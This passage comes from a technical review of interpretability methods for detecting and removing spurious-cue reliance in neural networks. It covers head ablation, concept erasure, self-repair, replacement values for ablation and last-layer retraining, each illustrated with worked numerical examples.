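The researchers then ablated the heads that wrote the most label information, and the mean loss on conflict inputs fell from 30 to 6 points. The table, calculated from their accuracies, shows for each actor how accuracy changes when the planted name replaces the original one.

| | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actor in positive reviews (conflict) | −19.6 | −0.8 |
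| Good actor in negative reviews (conflict) | −40.9 | −11.3 |
| Bad actor in negative reviews (aligned) | +16.2 | +1.7 |
| Good actor in positive reviews (aligned) | +15.2 | +7.2 |

The average hides a large difference between the two names. On conflict inputs, ablation removed 96% of the bad actor's effect but only 72% of the good actor's. On aligned inputs, the figures were 90% and about half. The network still loses 11 points when the good actor appears in a negative review, so it still relies substantially on that name.

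The most natural explanation is that the researchers located the Label Heads using only the bad actor. Their appendix supports this. With the same training settings, the three most important heads were 10.10, 10.0 and 11.6 for the bad actor in positive reviews, and three entirely different heads, 11.1, 10.6 and 11.2, for the good actor in negative reviews. However, the main experiment found 11.2, 10.10 and 10.6 for the bad actor, so the ranking also varies between trained networks. Alternatively, the same heads might carry both names, and ablating them might leave more of the good actor's effect on conflict inputs because that effect was about twice as large to begin with. This can't easily explain the aligned inputs, where both effects started at about the same size. But accuracy there was already near its ceiling for the good actor, which may have hidden a larger shift in the logit.

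Ablating components located with one version of a cue gives weak evidence about whether the network relies on its other versions. In Waterbirds, heads or neurons found by swapping a lake for a forest may not be the ones that respond to a beach. A researcher should locate components with several versions of the cue and test the ablation on versions not used in the search.

*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) studies a network that tends to follow names. It ranks heads on one set of examples and tests them on another, with random heads as a control. It also uses two rearrangements of the names besides the original one. On held-out examples with the original rearrangement, ablating the top ten heads lowered the rate of following the name from 75.0% to 66.9%, and ablating the top twenty lowered it to 65.0%. The confidence intervals overlap, and most of the reliance remained.

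Eshuijs and colleagues do not list the heads they ablated or report a random-head control. However, general damage to the network is unlikely to explain the result, because accuracy with the original names changed by less than one point. They caution that later heads can compensate for ablated ones.

Inserting the route reproduced 57% of the bad actor's effect, while ablation removed 96%. These percentages can differ because insertion and removal are different tests. Ablation also deletes everything else a head carries, and the ablated set may have included heads outside the tested route. Accuracy doesn't measure logit shifts that leave the label unchanged, so the effect that remains after ablation could be larger than the 0.8 points measured.

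### Weak cues may have no clear location

In another result from the appendix, the effect of the planted names passed through a few components when the names were frequent. When the names were rarer, more components seemed to be involved, and the most important head reacted almost equally to planted and random names. Ablation may therefore work best on strong shortcuts and worst on the weak reliance that remains after a network has learned the core feature. But the names hardly changed accuracy in most of the networks trained at the two lowest frequencies, so some of the components found there may be noise.

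Even strong shortcuts may have no clear location in an image network. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) retrained parts of networks on data with and without the shortcut and found that no single layer was responsible for it. Earlier parts mainly helped to encode the spurious cue, while later parts mainly caused the core feature to be lost. Ablating one layer would not reveal this difference between earlier and later parts.

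### Attribution scores based on the heads

Eshuijs and colleagues also used the heads to build an attribution method, *Head-based Token Attribution* (HTA). For each token $i$, it calculates

$$\text{HTA}(i) = \sum_{(l,h)\in\mathcal H} A^{l,h}_{T,i}\;\text{LD}\big(x_i^{l-1}W^{l,h}_{VO}\big).$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the set of heads that write a lot of label information, and $A^{l,h}_{T,i}$ is the attention from head $h$ in layer $l$ to token $i$ just before the network answers. The remaining factor is the logit difference that the head would write if it copied only that token. The score is therefore high if an important head attends to a token and extracts evidence for a label from it.

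They compared HTA with LIME and Integrated Gradients on 1,000 positive reviews, using two versions of each review, one with the bad actor and one with a random name. A useful method should score the bad actor higher than the random name, so a method that highlights every name would fail.

HTA and LIME separated planted names from neutral ones better than Integrated Gradients did, measured by the chance that a randomly chosen planted name scores higher than a randomly chosen neutral one. HTA scored higher than LIME on Cohen's *d*, the difference between the mean scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. A wide gap matters in practice because the user has to choose a threshold. HTA also needs only one run of the network per review, while LIME needs at least a thousand.

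The researchers designed HTA after finding that this shortcut acts through a few late heads, so the test favours it. HTA may miss a cue that acts mainly through MLPs or is spread over many weak heads. It can also give a high score to the wrong token. For example, a sentence's final full stop may get a high score when the network has gathered the sentence's meaning there. The comparison used absolute scores, so it did not test whether the methods identified which label the name made more likely. It also did not include a network that had learned the shortcut and then stopped using it.

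### Removing a direction instead of a component

A cue may be spread over many neurons or heads and still correspond to a single direction in the space of activations. If $z$ is an activation and $w$ is a direction of length 1, a researcher can remove the component of $z$ along $w$:

$$\tilde z = z - \langle z,w\rangle\, w.$$

Everything at right angles to $w$ stays the same. For example, if $z=(3,4)$ and $w=(1,0)$, the result is $(0,4)$.

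This idea comes from concept erasure. Elazar and colleagues developed it into amnesic probing, which tests whether a network uses a property. Their method trains a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations, removes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats this on what remains until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common answer. The rest of the network then runs on the altered activations. A fall in accuracy suggests that the network used the property.

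They applied this to BERT and measured how well it could still predict words. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions.

| Property erased | Directions removed | Accuracy before | After erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine categories | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse categories | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
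| Named entities | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The random control shows that the raw losses can be misleading. Erasing syntactic dependency lowered accuracy by 87 points, but removing random directions lowered it by 82, because either operation destroys almost the whole activation. Elazar and colleagues conclude that the first four properties are all important for word prediction. The evidence is good for part of speech and named entities, but for dependency the loss was only about 5 points larger than the control's.

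They also checked whether erasure had removed more than the intended property by giving the later part of the network the correct value of the property and retraining that part. Accuracy nearly returned to its original level or exceeded it for every property in the table except dependency, where it reached only 74%. This control is useful for spurious cues too. If supplying the background label to a network whose background directions have been erased doesn't restore its performance on aligned images, the erasure has probably also damaged information about the bird.

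### The Ablation Gap and its confounded direction

Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, use a single direction to test image networks. For CelebA, where the label is blond hair and the cue is gender, they calculate the average activation for men and for women. The direction $w$ is the difference between these averages, scaled to length 1. They remove it, leave the final classifier unchanged and compare the loss of accuracy in the two groups:

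$$\text{AblGap} = \big|\Delta\text{Acc}_R-\Delta\text{Acc}_U\big|,$$

where $R$ and $U$ are the images with and without the attribute. The gap was 55.5 points for a network trained with Just Train Twice, a method that gives more weight in a second round of training to the images that a first network got wrong.

The result looks like strong reliance on gender, but Deng and colleagues explicitly warn against that conclusion, because the direction may also carry information about the class. A small example shows how serious this can be. Suppose a network's activations contain only hair colour, with +1 for blond and −1 for other hair. With CelebA's shares of blond women (24%) and blond men (2%), the averages are

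$$0.24-0.76=-0.52 \quad\text{for women}, \qquad 0.02-0.98=-0.96 \quad\text{for men}.$$

The averages differ only in hair colour, so the supposed gender direction is the hair direction, and removing it deletes the core feature, hair colour. If the classifier then answers "not blond" for everyone, accuracy on data with these proportions falls from 100% to 76% for women and 98% for men. The Ablation Gap is then 22 points, although the network doesn't use gender.

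Calculating the direction separately within each class avoids this particular error. In the example, blond men and blond women have identical activations, as do non-blond men and women, so there is no gender direction to remove. Lu and Ji do this in their restoration test, comparing backgrounds among birds of the same class. Deng and colleagues suggest balanced or class-adjusted directions as a further check.

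The absolute value also hides whether the removed component helped or hurt. A large gap could mean that the removal had opposite effects on the two groups, or that it damaged one and left the other unchanged. Groups that contain only men or only women also mix aligned and conflict images. Reporting the signed change for each combination of class and cue would solve both problems. A more careful way of removing the cue would also help. Deng and colleagues mention LEACE, which erases a concept in one calculation and guarantees that no linear trace of it remains in the transformed activations.

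### When deleting an internal feature does less than blurring the picture

When researchers don't know which direction to remove, a *sparse autoencoder* can suggest candidates. This is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers hope that each feature will have a recognisable meaning. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) compared ablating such features with damaging the picture. The features represented aircraft parts, not spurious cues, but the comparison applies to both.

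Sharma trained an image network to distinguish 70 families of aircraft, then trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on the network's last feature maps, which have 7 × 7 locations. Sharma chose eight interpretable features, such as those for landing gear or cabin windows, tested each on the 50 image patches that activated it most strongly, and averaged the results over the eight features.

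| Intervention | Fall in the correct class's logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the patch and its neighbours (3 × 3) | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random 3 × 3 region | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Blur the patch alone | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Suppress the feature at all 49 locations | 0.098 | 0% |
| Suppress the feature at the patch only | 0.007 | 0% |

Suppressing a random feature had almost no effect, so the 0.098 effect is probably real. But it is only about 1/46 the size of the larger blur's effect.

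Sharma's explanation is that the evidence for an aircraft is spread across many features. The landing gear alone may activate many, and the wings, engines and windows provide further evidence, so one feature accounts for little of the total. If so, ablating one feature underestimates how much the network uses the landing gear, because it removes only a small part of how the network represents the landing gear.

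Alternatively, the features may be useful labels for regions but not the units the classifier works with. A feature might respond reliably to landing gear while the classifier depends on other information from the same region. At least most of the blur's effect doesn't pass through the chosen feature. Blurring the patch alone lowered the logit by 0.478 and the feature's activation by 0.310. That is at most a fifth of the average activation, which must have been at least 1.578 because blurring the larger region lowered it by that much. Deleting the feature completely at the same location lowered the logit by only 0.007.

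These interventions are unequal in other ways. The network averages its 49 locations before classifying the image, so changing one location has little effect on the result. A blur can affect many locations, because each one responds to a large area of the picture, and it also removes everything else in the blurred region. Comparing the interventions therefore can't show which of the two readings is correct.

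Ablating a feature may also have no effect because the feature was never active. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested for this in a small artificial network whose true features were known. In a well-trained sparse autoencoder, 2 of the 22 features that matched a true feature almost perfectly in direction never activated when that feature was present. In a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, the same was true of 1 of 7 matched features. This can't explain Sharma's result, since Sharma tested each feature on the patches where it was most active. But it could mislead a researcher who chooses a feature because its direction resembles the cue's. Reporting how often the feature is active on inputs with the cue would reveal the problem.

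Ablating groups of related features, which Sharma proposes as future work, would help separate the two interpretations. If suppressing all the features that respond to landing gear lowers the logit about as much as editing the landing gear out of the picture, the evidence was distributed among those features. If the effect stays small, the classifier probably depends on something in that region that the chosen features don't represent.

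## Errors of ablation: redundancy, compensation and the choice of replacement value

Ablating a component that carries the cue can have little effect, because another component also carries the cue or later components compensate for the loss. Ablation can also have a large effect for reasons unrelated to the cue. The replacement value may disrupt the rest of the network, or the component may also help compute the core feature. Most of the evidence on these errors comes from language models on tasks without a spurious cue.

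### Two routes for the same cue

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, both detect water in the background, and a later unit passes on the larger of their signals. Each signal is 1 over water and 0 over land. Over water the unit outputs max(1, 1) = 1. Setting A to zero gives max(0, 1) = 1, and setting B to zero gives max(1, 0) = 1, so neither ablation changes the output. Setting both to zero gives 0. A researcher who ablated one head at a time would conclude that neither carries the cue, even though replacing water with land lowers the output by 1. If the signals over water were 1 and 0.8, the single ablations would lower the output by 0.2 and 0, a total of only a fifth of the cue's effect.

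Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this error to ablation's reliance on the counterfactual definition of a cause, under which C causes E if E would not have happened without C. In a standard philosophical counterexample, a case of *overdetermination*, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have been enough to break it. The bottle would still have broken if either rock had been missing, so by this definition neither rock broke it. Something similar can happen in a network when two neurons each drive a third close to its maximum, so that removing either one alone has little effect.

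Mueller expects redundancy to be common, since researchers can often prune a network without much loss of performance. But he acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes usually add up in these models, each with a measurable effect. The two heads above are therefore an extreme case, and partial redundancy is more likely in practice.

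Ablating sets of components solves the problem in principle, but the number of sets grows quickly. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise, but a search that adds the component with the largest effect at each step can miss both A and B, because ablating either one alone has no effect. His other suggestion, to inject activations as well as remove them, works better here. Giving either A or B alone its "water" value on a picture of land raises the output from 0 to 1.

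### Backup heads and self-repair

In a related case, which philosophers call *preemption*, one cause is active and the other takes effect only if the first fails. Researchers have found this in language models. GPT-2 small can complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three attention heads, the *name movers*, do much of the copying. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that other heads took over when these were ablated. McGrath and colleagues later found similar compensation, which is generally called *self-repair*, after removing whole layers from a larger model, and they named it the Hydra effect.

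Compensation can hide most of a component's importance. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating the three name movers changes the correct name's lead over the other name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Ablating them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual ablations combined.

Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of single heads in the intact network can't always distinguish an inactive backup from an irrelevant head. Their method therefore measures each head's ablation effect before and after removing the name movers, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. The researcher has to know the main components already, so the method can only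 complete an existing list of components that carry a cue.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured compensation on ordinary text. When an attention head is ablated, they define self-repair as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to that logit. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes later components more than made up for the loss, and the prediction improved.

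Part of the repair comes from *layer normalisation*, the step that divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its size before the network computes its output. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the same step then amplifies everything that remains. If $\ell$ is the original logit, $\Delta h$ the change in the head's direct contribution, and $S$ and $S'$ the normalisation factors before and after the ablation, then

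$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta h.$$

If the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda found that normalisation offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

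Another part of the compensation comes from neurons that partly cancel what an earlier component writes. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. On a given text, a few neurons often accounted for much of the compensation. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last layer made up for at least 10% of the head's effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons differed between texts, and in a smaller model no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the words.

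Attention heads can cancel earlier output too. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the logit of a word when earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", the head makes a second "love" less likely, which favours "war". In the name task, this head and a similar one lower the logit of the correct name, which the name movers raise. Ablating the name movers leaves these two heads with little to suppress, so they lower that logit less. The paper attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to the two heads. The backup heads, by contrast, contribute little at first and start to promote the correct name only after the ablation.

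### Repair, or the release of an existing coupling

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had thought unlikely. In Ahmad et al.'s account, later components already respond to a component before it is ablated, and ablation only changes the size of the signal they respond to.

They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the asserted fact. Let $a$ be a component's activation on one statement, $a'$ its activation on the partner, and $m$ the midpoint between them. Replacing the activation with a value $v$ then administers the dose

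$$d(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, and a dose of −1 replaces it with the partner's activation. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint between the two, which favours neither statement.

For example, suppose a component's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 2. Setting the activation to zero gives the true statement a dose of 2(2 − 0)/(1 − 3) = −2, twice as far from the midpoint as a full swap. The false statement gets a dose of +2, so zeroing strengthens its original signal. The component no longer distinguishes the two statements, but later layers receive a value outside the range from 1 to 3.

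Mean ablation has an average dose of about zero if the data are balanced, but individual doses can be large when a component barely distinguishes the two statements, because the formula divides by the difference between the component's values on the two. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, doses reached 5.1 in either direction. For the two name-mover heads they studied, the mean-ablation dose fell outside −1 to 1 on 8% of the sentence pairs for one head and 40% for the other. Resampling, which takes the value from a randomly chosen input, gives a dose near 1 or −1 on balanced data, depending on the input's class.

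Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much later components, mostly single neurons, contributed to the correct answer at different doses. Their proposed law is a straight line,

$$E_r(d) = o_r + \gamma_r d,$$

where $o_r$ is component $r$'s contribution at dose 0 and $\gamma_r$ is the strength of its coupling. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B has $o_r$ = −0.20 and $\gamma_r$ = −0.65. On the fitted line, it lowers the correct answer's lead by 0.85 in the intact model and by only 0.20 at dose 0. An ablation study would record a gain of 0.65 and might conclude that the neuron had stepped in to help, although it had only become less of a hindrance.

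Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, the sign that compensation requires. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ±½ fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model, but joining neighbouring measured points gave a fit four times better, so the true response is slightly curved. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten later heads in the name task followed the law, all with negative slopes. McDougall and colleagues' copy-suppression head had by far the steepest slope.

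The evidence covers one true-or-false task and the name task. The response levels off beyond a full swap. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 52 neurons for their connection to words about truth and falsity, so the neurons may not be typical. Their results also don't rule out components that are inactive in the intact network and switch on only after an ablation. Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads this way, but five of the seven that Ahmad and colleagues tested had a reliable negative slope.

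The extra damage from joint ablation doesn't settle the disagreement. In the earlier example, a head adds 1 and a neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, for a total of 0.3. Ablating the head lowers the total by 0.3, ablating the neuron raises it by 0.7, and ablating both lowers it by 0.3. If an increase counts as negative damage, the single ablations sum to −0.4, so the joint damage of 0.3 is larger even though no component switches on. Intermediate doses are more informative, because a component that switches on should show a threshold.

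The two mechanisms affect the measurement of a spurious cue differently. Suppose the head that adds 1 carries the cue and the neuron cancels 0.7 of it. Editing the cue then changes the output by 0.3, and so does ablating the head, so the ablation measures the head's total effect correctly even though the head itself writes 1. With a backup head, the ablation misses an effect of the cue, because the cue can still reach the output through the backup.

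### Replacement values that disrupt the network

Every constant replacement value removes all of a component's information about the input, but some values do additional damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information *deletion* and the additional damage *spoofing*. The replacement may make the network process the input as if it were a different one, or it may be inconsistent with the other components' outputs and produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training. If zeroing a head that detects backgrounds lowers accuracy, the network may have relied on the background, or the zero may have disrupted the later layers.

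Their solution is to replace the component with the constant that does the least damage,

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;a),\,M(x)\big),$$

where $M(x)$ is the network's normal output, $M(x;a)$ the output when the component has the value $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss from the difference between them. They find $a^*$ by gradient descent. No other method that ignores the input can do less damage on average. Even a randomly drawn replacement has an expected loss that is an average over constants, and none of those constants has a lower loss than $a^*$. Li and Janson conclude that any damage beyond this minimum must be spoofing.

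The table compares several ablation methods applied to the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small in the name task. One method took the replacement value from a *counterfactual input*, the same sentence with other names, so it could preserve information about the rest of the sentence. For each method, the table gives the damage for the median component and the rank correlation with the counterfactual method.

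| Replacement value | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with the counterfactual method |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Random other input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual input | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

Zero ablation made the median component look nine times as important as optimal ablation did, and mean ablation made it look three times as important. The choice of replacement value also affected which components seemed to matter most. Counterfactual and optimal ablation agreed closely, which is encouraging for cue studies, where the counterfactual input would be the same picture or text with the cue edited. But both results come from a single task.

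Zero ablation can also understate a component's importance. Rushing and Nanda compared three replacements and found that zero ablation disturbed normalisation most. Zeroing one head's output sometimes raised the correct word's logit, even though the head had been contributing to the correct prediction.

Optimal ablation reduces spoofing, but it makes redundancy harder to detect. In the example with heads A and B, setting A to zero leaves the output unchanged on every picture, so zero is the optimal constant and A appears to have no importance. If the researcher instead sets A to a constant $c$ between 0 and 1, the output is 1 over water and $c$ over land, so swapping the background changes it by $1-c$. If half of the pictures show water, mean ablation sets $c$ to 0.5, and A appears to carry half of the cue's effect. With $c=1$, A appears to carry all of it, because the constant also blocks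 B's signal. Depending on the constant, ablating the same head can therefore attribute any share of the cue's effect to A, from none to all, even though the later layers always receive a value within A's normal range.

### Components that also serve the core feature

Suppose one neuron in the imaginary bird classifier contributes 2 of the 5 for a waterbird as well as the background's +1 or −1. Setting it to zero lowers the score of a waterbird over water from 6 to 3 and that of a waterbird over land from 4 to 3. The fall of 3 on the aligned picture, over water, is three times the background's contribution. Swapping the background changes the score by 2 before the ablation and by 0 afterwards, which correctly shows that the ablation removed the classifier's reliance on the cue. On a picture with a neutral background, the score falls from 5 to 3, which shows the damage to the core feature.

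How well spurious and core features separate into different neurons depends on the network. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) ranks the neurons of a pretrained ResNet-50 by how strongly they respond to the background. New linear classifiers that used only the 50 least background-responsive neurons had clearly better worst-group accuracy than the baseline, and the improvement persisted with up to 260 neurons. Another pretrained network, DINOv2, had no distinctive spurious neurons. Where selecting neurons made the results worse, the most likely explanation, according to the paper, is that individual neurons mixed spurious and core features.

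### Checks on an ablation result

Researchers studying spurious cues have already ablated sets of components, including the heads that carried the planted actor names and the three X-ray heads in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*. They chose these heads because each stood out in the intact network, so they could have missed redundant or inactive ones. Gong and colleagues address this problem by searching for heads whose importance grows after an ablation, but they did this on the name task, and the method needs testing on a known shortcut.

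Li and Janson, Rushing and Nanda, and Ahmad and colleagues also used language tasks without a spurious cue when they compared replacement values. A researcher could easily apply the dose formula to a cue by using the original input and its counterfactual edit as the pair, then report the dose for each input and test whether the conclusion holds at several doses. As with matching suppression strength at the input, the reason is that two ablations may have different effects only because one moved the activations further.

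Random controls are more common in work on cues. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) examines a network that matches images with text. It replaces suspected heads with their mean activation, then does the same to equally many random heads from the same layers, for example two from layer 21 and one each from layers 22 and 23, repeating the random draw ten times. Matching the layers matters because a head's layer affects how much removing it changes the output.

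Gong and colleagues used a stricter control, drawing 5,000 random sets of three heads and keeping the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and overall change in output. Removing these sets didn't reveal the backup heads, so general damage can't explain the original result. A cue study could use the same control to test whether an improvement on conflict inputs is specific to the chosen heads.

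Accuracy on inputs without the cue helps detect damage to the core feature. In the actor-name study, this accuracy barely changed. Logits would be a more sensitive measure.

The most informative check is to repeat the cue edit after the ablation. The actor-name study detected the remaining reliance on one of the names by swapping them again. This check also avoids the normalisation error. In the bird classifier, removing a neuron that carries only the background gives a score of 5 on both backgrounds. If normalisation then amplifies everything by 2%, both scores become 5.1. The fall from 6 to 5.1 understates the background's contribution, but the two scores are still equal, so the edit correctly shows no remaining reliance on the background.

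The X-ray study shows why the prediction needs to be measured when the image is edited. Painting over the annotations increased the main head's attention to the lungs by 52% in the affected images. The study treats this as proof that the annotation signal is strong, but the experiment measured attention, not the diagnosis. Recording the diagnosis before and after the edit would show whether the annotations affected it. If they did, and still did after the ablation, redundancy would be a much better explanation for the ablation's lack of a specific effect.

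If editing the cue still changes the output after the ablation, the cue can reach the output without the ablated components. It may not have done so in the intact network, because the ablation may have activated a backup. If the edit no longer changes the output, the ablated components may have carried the whole effect, or the replacement value may have blocked other routes, as it did when A was set to 1. Blocking is a less likely explanation if the result holds for several replacement values and the network still recognises the core feature with each one.

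## Probing, retraining and restoration: whether the cue is still available to the network

Repeating the cue edit after an ablation shows whether the cue still affects the output. Even if it doesn't, the network may still encode the cue in its activations, and further training might restore the cue's influence. Researchers have studied this possibility by reading the cue from the activations, replacing the last layer, and pushing the activations in the cue's direction.

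### Reading the cue with a linear probe

To probe a Waterbirds network for the background, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Freeze the network and run it on images with labelled backgrounds.
2. Record the activations at one layer. In a ResNet-50, the last layer receives a list $h$ of 2,048 numbers for each image.
3. On some of the images, fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $\varphi(w\cdot h+b)$ predicts the probability of a water background.
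4. Measure the probe's accuracy on the other images.

If the images keep the training correlation between bird and background, a probe can predict the background with about 95% accuracy by recognising the bird. Lu and Ji avoid this by also probing within each class.

The network's last layer also computes a weighted sum, $v\cdot h$ plus a constant, but training fits $v$ to predict the label, so $v$ and $w$ can point in unrelated directions. Suppose $h$ contains only two numbers, one for the bird and one for the background, each +1 or −1. The weights $v=(5,1)$ give the imaginary bird classifier. With $v=(5,0)$ the background has no effect on the output, but a probe with $w=(0,1)$ still identifies it perfectly. Probe accuracy is also a poor measure of the size of an effect. If the background's number shrank to ±0.01 and there was no noise, a probe could still be right on every image, although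 the background's effect on the output with $v=(5,1)$ would be a hundred times smaller.

### Replacing the last layer

A probe for the label can serve as a repair. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proceed as follows:

1. Train a network on the correlated data as usual, then discard its last layer.
2. From the validation data, take every example in the smallest group and equally many from each of the others. For Waterbirds this gives 133 images per group, or 532 in total.
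3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the activations, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.
4. Repeat this with ten random selections and use the average weights as the new last layer.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. No other layer changed, so the activations must already have contained much of the information needed to classify the conflict inputs.

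Removing the background gave a similar result. Networks trained on Waterbirds at λ = 0.95 and λ = 1 had worst-group accuracies of 73.8% and 38.4% on ordinary test images, but both reached about 94% when the same birds were shown on a plain grey background. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the logit for a full image was close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone, which supports the two-feature model's assumption of additivity.

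In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues asked whether training methods designed for robustness produce better features or only a better last layer. One method they studied was Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after last-layer retraining.

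| Training method | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after | CelebA, before | CelebA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.9% | 91.1% | 44.0% | 89.4% |
| Group DRO, best checkpoint | 90.7% | 89.9% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO, final checkpoint | 68.5% | 88.2% | 66.3% | 90.4% |

After retraining, the differences between methods almost disappear. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO mainly improves the weighting of features in the last layer. These two papers first showed that networks failing on conflict inputs often contain the core feature.

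### How much of the core feature came from pretraining

The Waterbirds result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the networks had already learned about birds from ImageNet. When Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a last layer to an ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 88.7%, about 4 points below the repaired network. Izmailov and colleagues used a larger network and more pretraining data, and got 94.0% without training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. They advise against using Waterbirds as a main test of feature learning. CelebA is more informative, because ImageNet features alone gave 73.1% there, while a network trained on CelebA from random initial weights reached 85.0% after last-layer retraining.

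Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on composite images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half. The bottom half determined the label and showed a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. At λ = 1, the networks followed the top half and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. When the bottom half showed digits or clothing, a new last layer still gave high accuracy.

The baseline network trained on the top halves alone, so it could not learn the core feature. A new last layer trained on its activations still reached 92.5% for the digits, 92.1% for the clothing and 61.4% for the vehicles. At λ = 1, only the digit network clearly beat this baseline, reaching about 99%. High accuracy on the clothing is therefore not evidence that the network learned to recognise clothing, since general-purpose shape detectors would have been enough. At λ = 0.95 and 0.99, the networks beat the baseline on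 all three tasks.

Later work has questioned whether last-layer retraining removes reliance on the cue. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that, on medical data, the method can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. In Kirichenko and colleagues' own texture experiments, retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on Geirhos and colleagues' repainted photographs raised its shape bias from 21% to 34%, far short of the 81% reached by training the whole network.

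### Where training loses the core feature

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* estimates how much of the failure lies before the last layer. It uses Waterbirds, CelebA and a version of CIFAR-10 watermarked with a handwritten digit in the corner. The researchers divided each of four image architectures into six blocks, with the final linear layer as the sixth. They trained on clean data, where the cue was random, and on skewed data, where it nearly always matched the label. In the more strongly skewed condition, λ was about 0.996 for the two-class datasets.

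Let $e$ be the error rate on clean test images and $K$ a set of blocks. The study defines two quantities:

$$\text{forgetting}(K) = e(K\text{ skewed, rest clean}) - e(\text{all clean}),$$

$$\text{encoding}(K) = e(\text{all skewed}) - e(K\text{ clean, rest skewed}).$$

Forgetting measures how much error remains when blocks $K$ come from a network trained on skewed data and the rest of the network learns from clean data. Remaining error suggests that those blocks have lost part of the core feature. Encoding measures how much error disappears when $K$ comes from a network trained on clean data and the rest learns from skewed data. If the error falls, the skewed version of $K$ must have made the rest more likely to use the cue.

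Blocks from two finished networks would not fit together, so the researchers trained the networks in parallel from the same initial weights. At each step, one network learned from a clean batch and the other from a skewed version of the same batch. The researchers then copied the blocks in $K$ from the first network to the second, or from the second to the first, so that the remaining blocks could adapt gradually.

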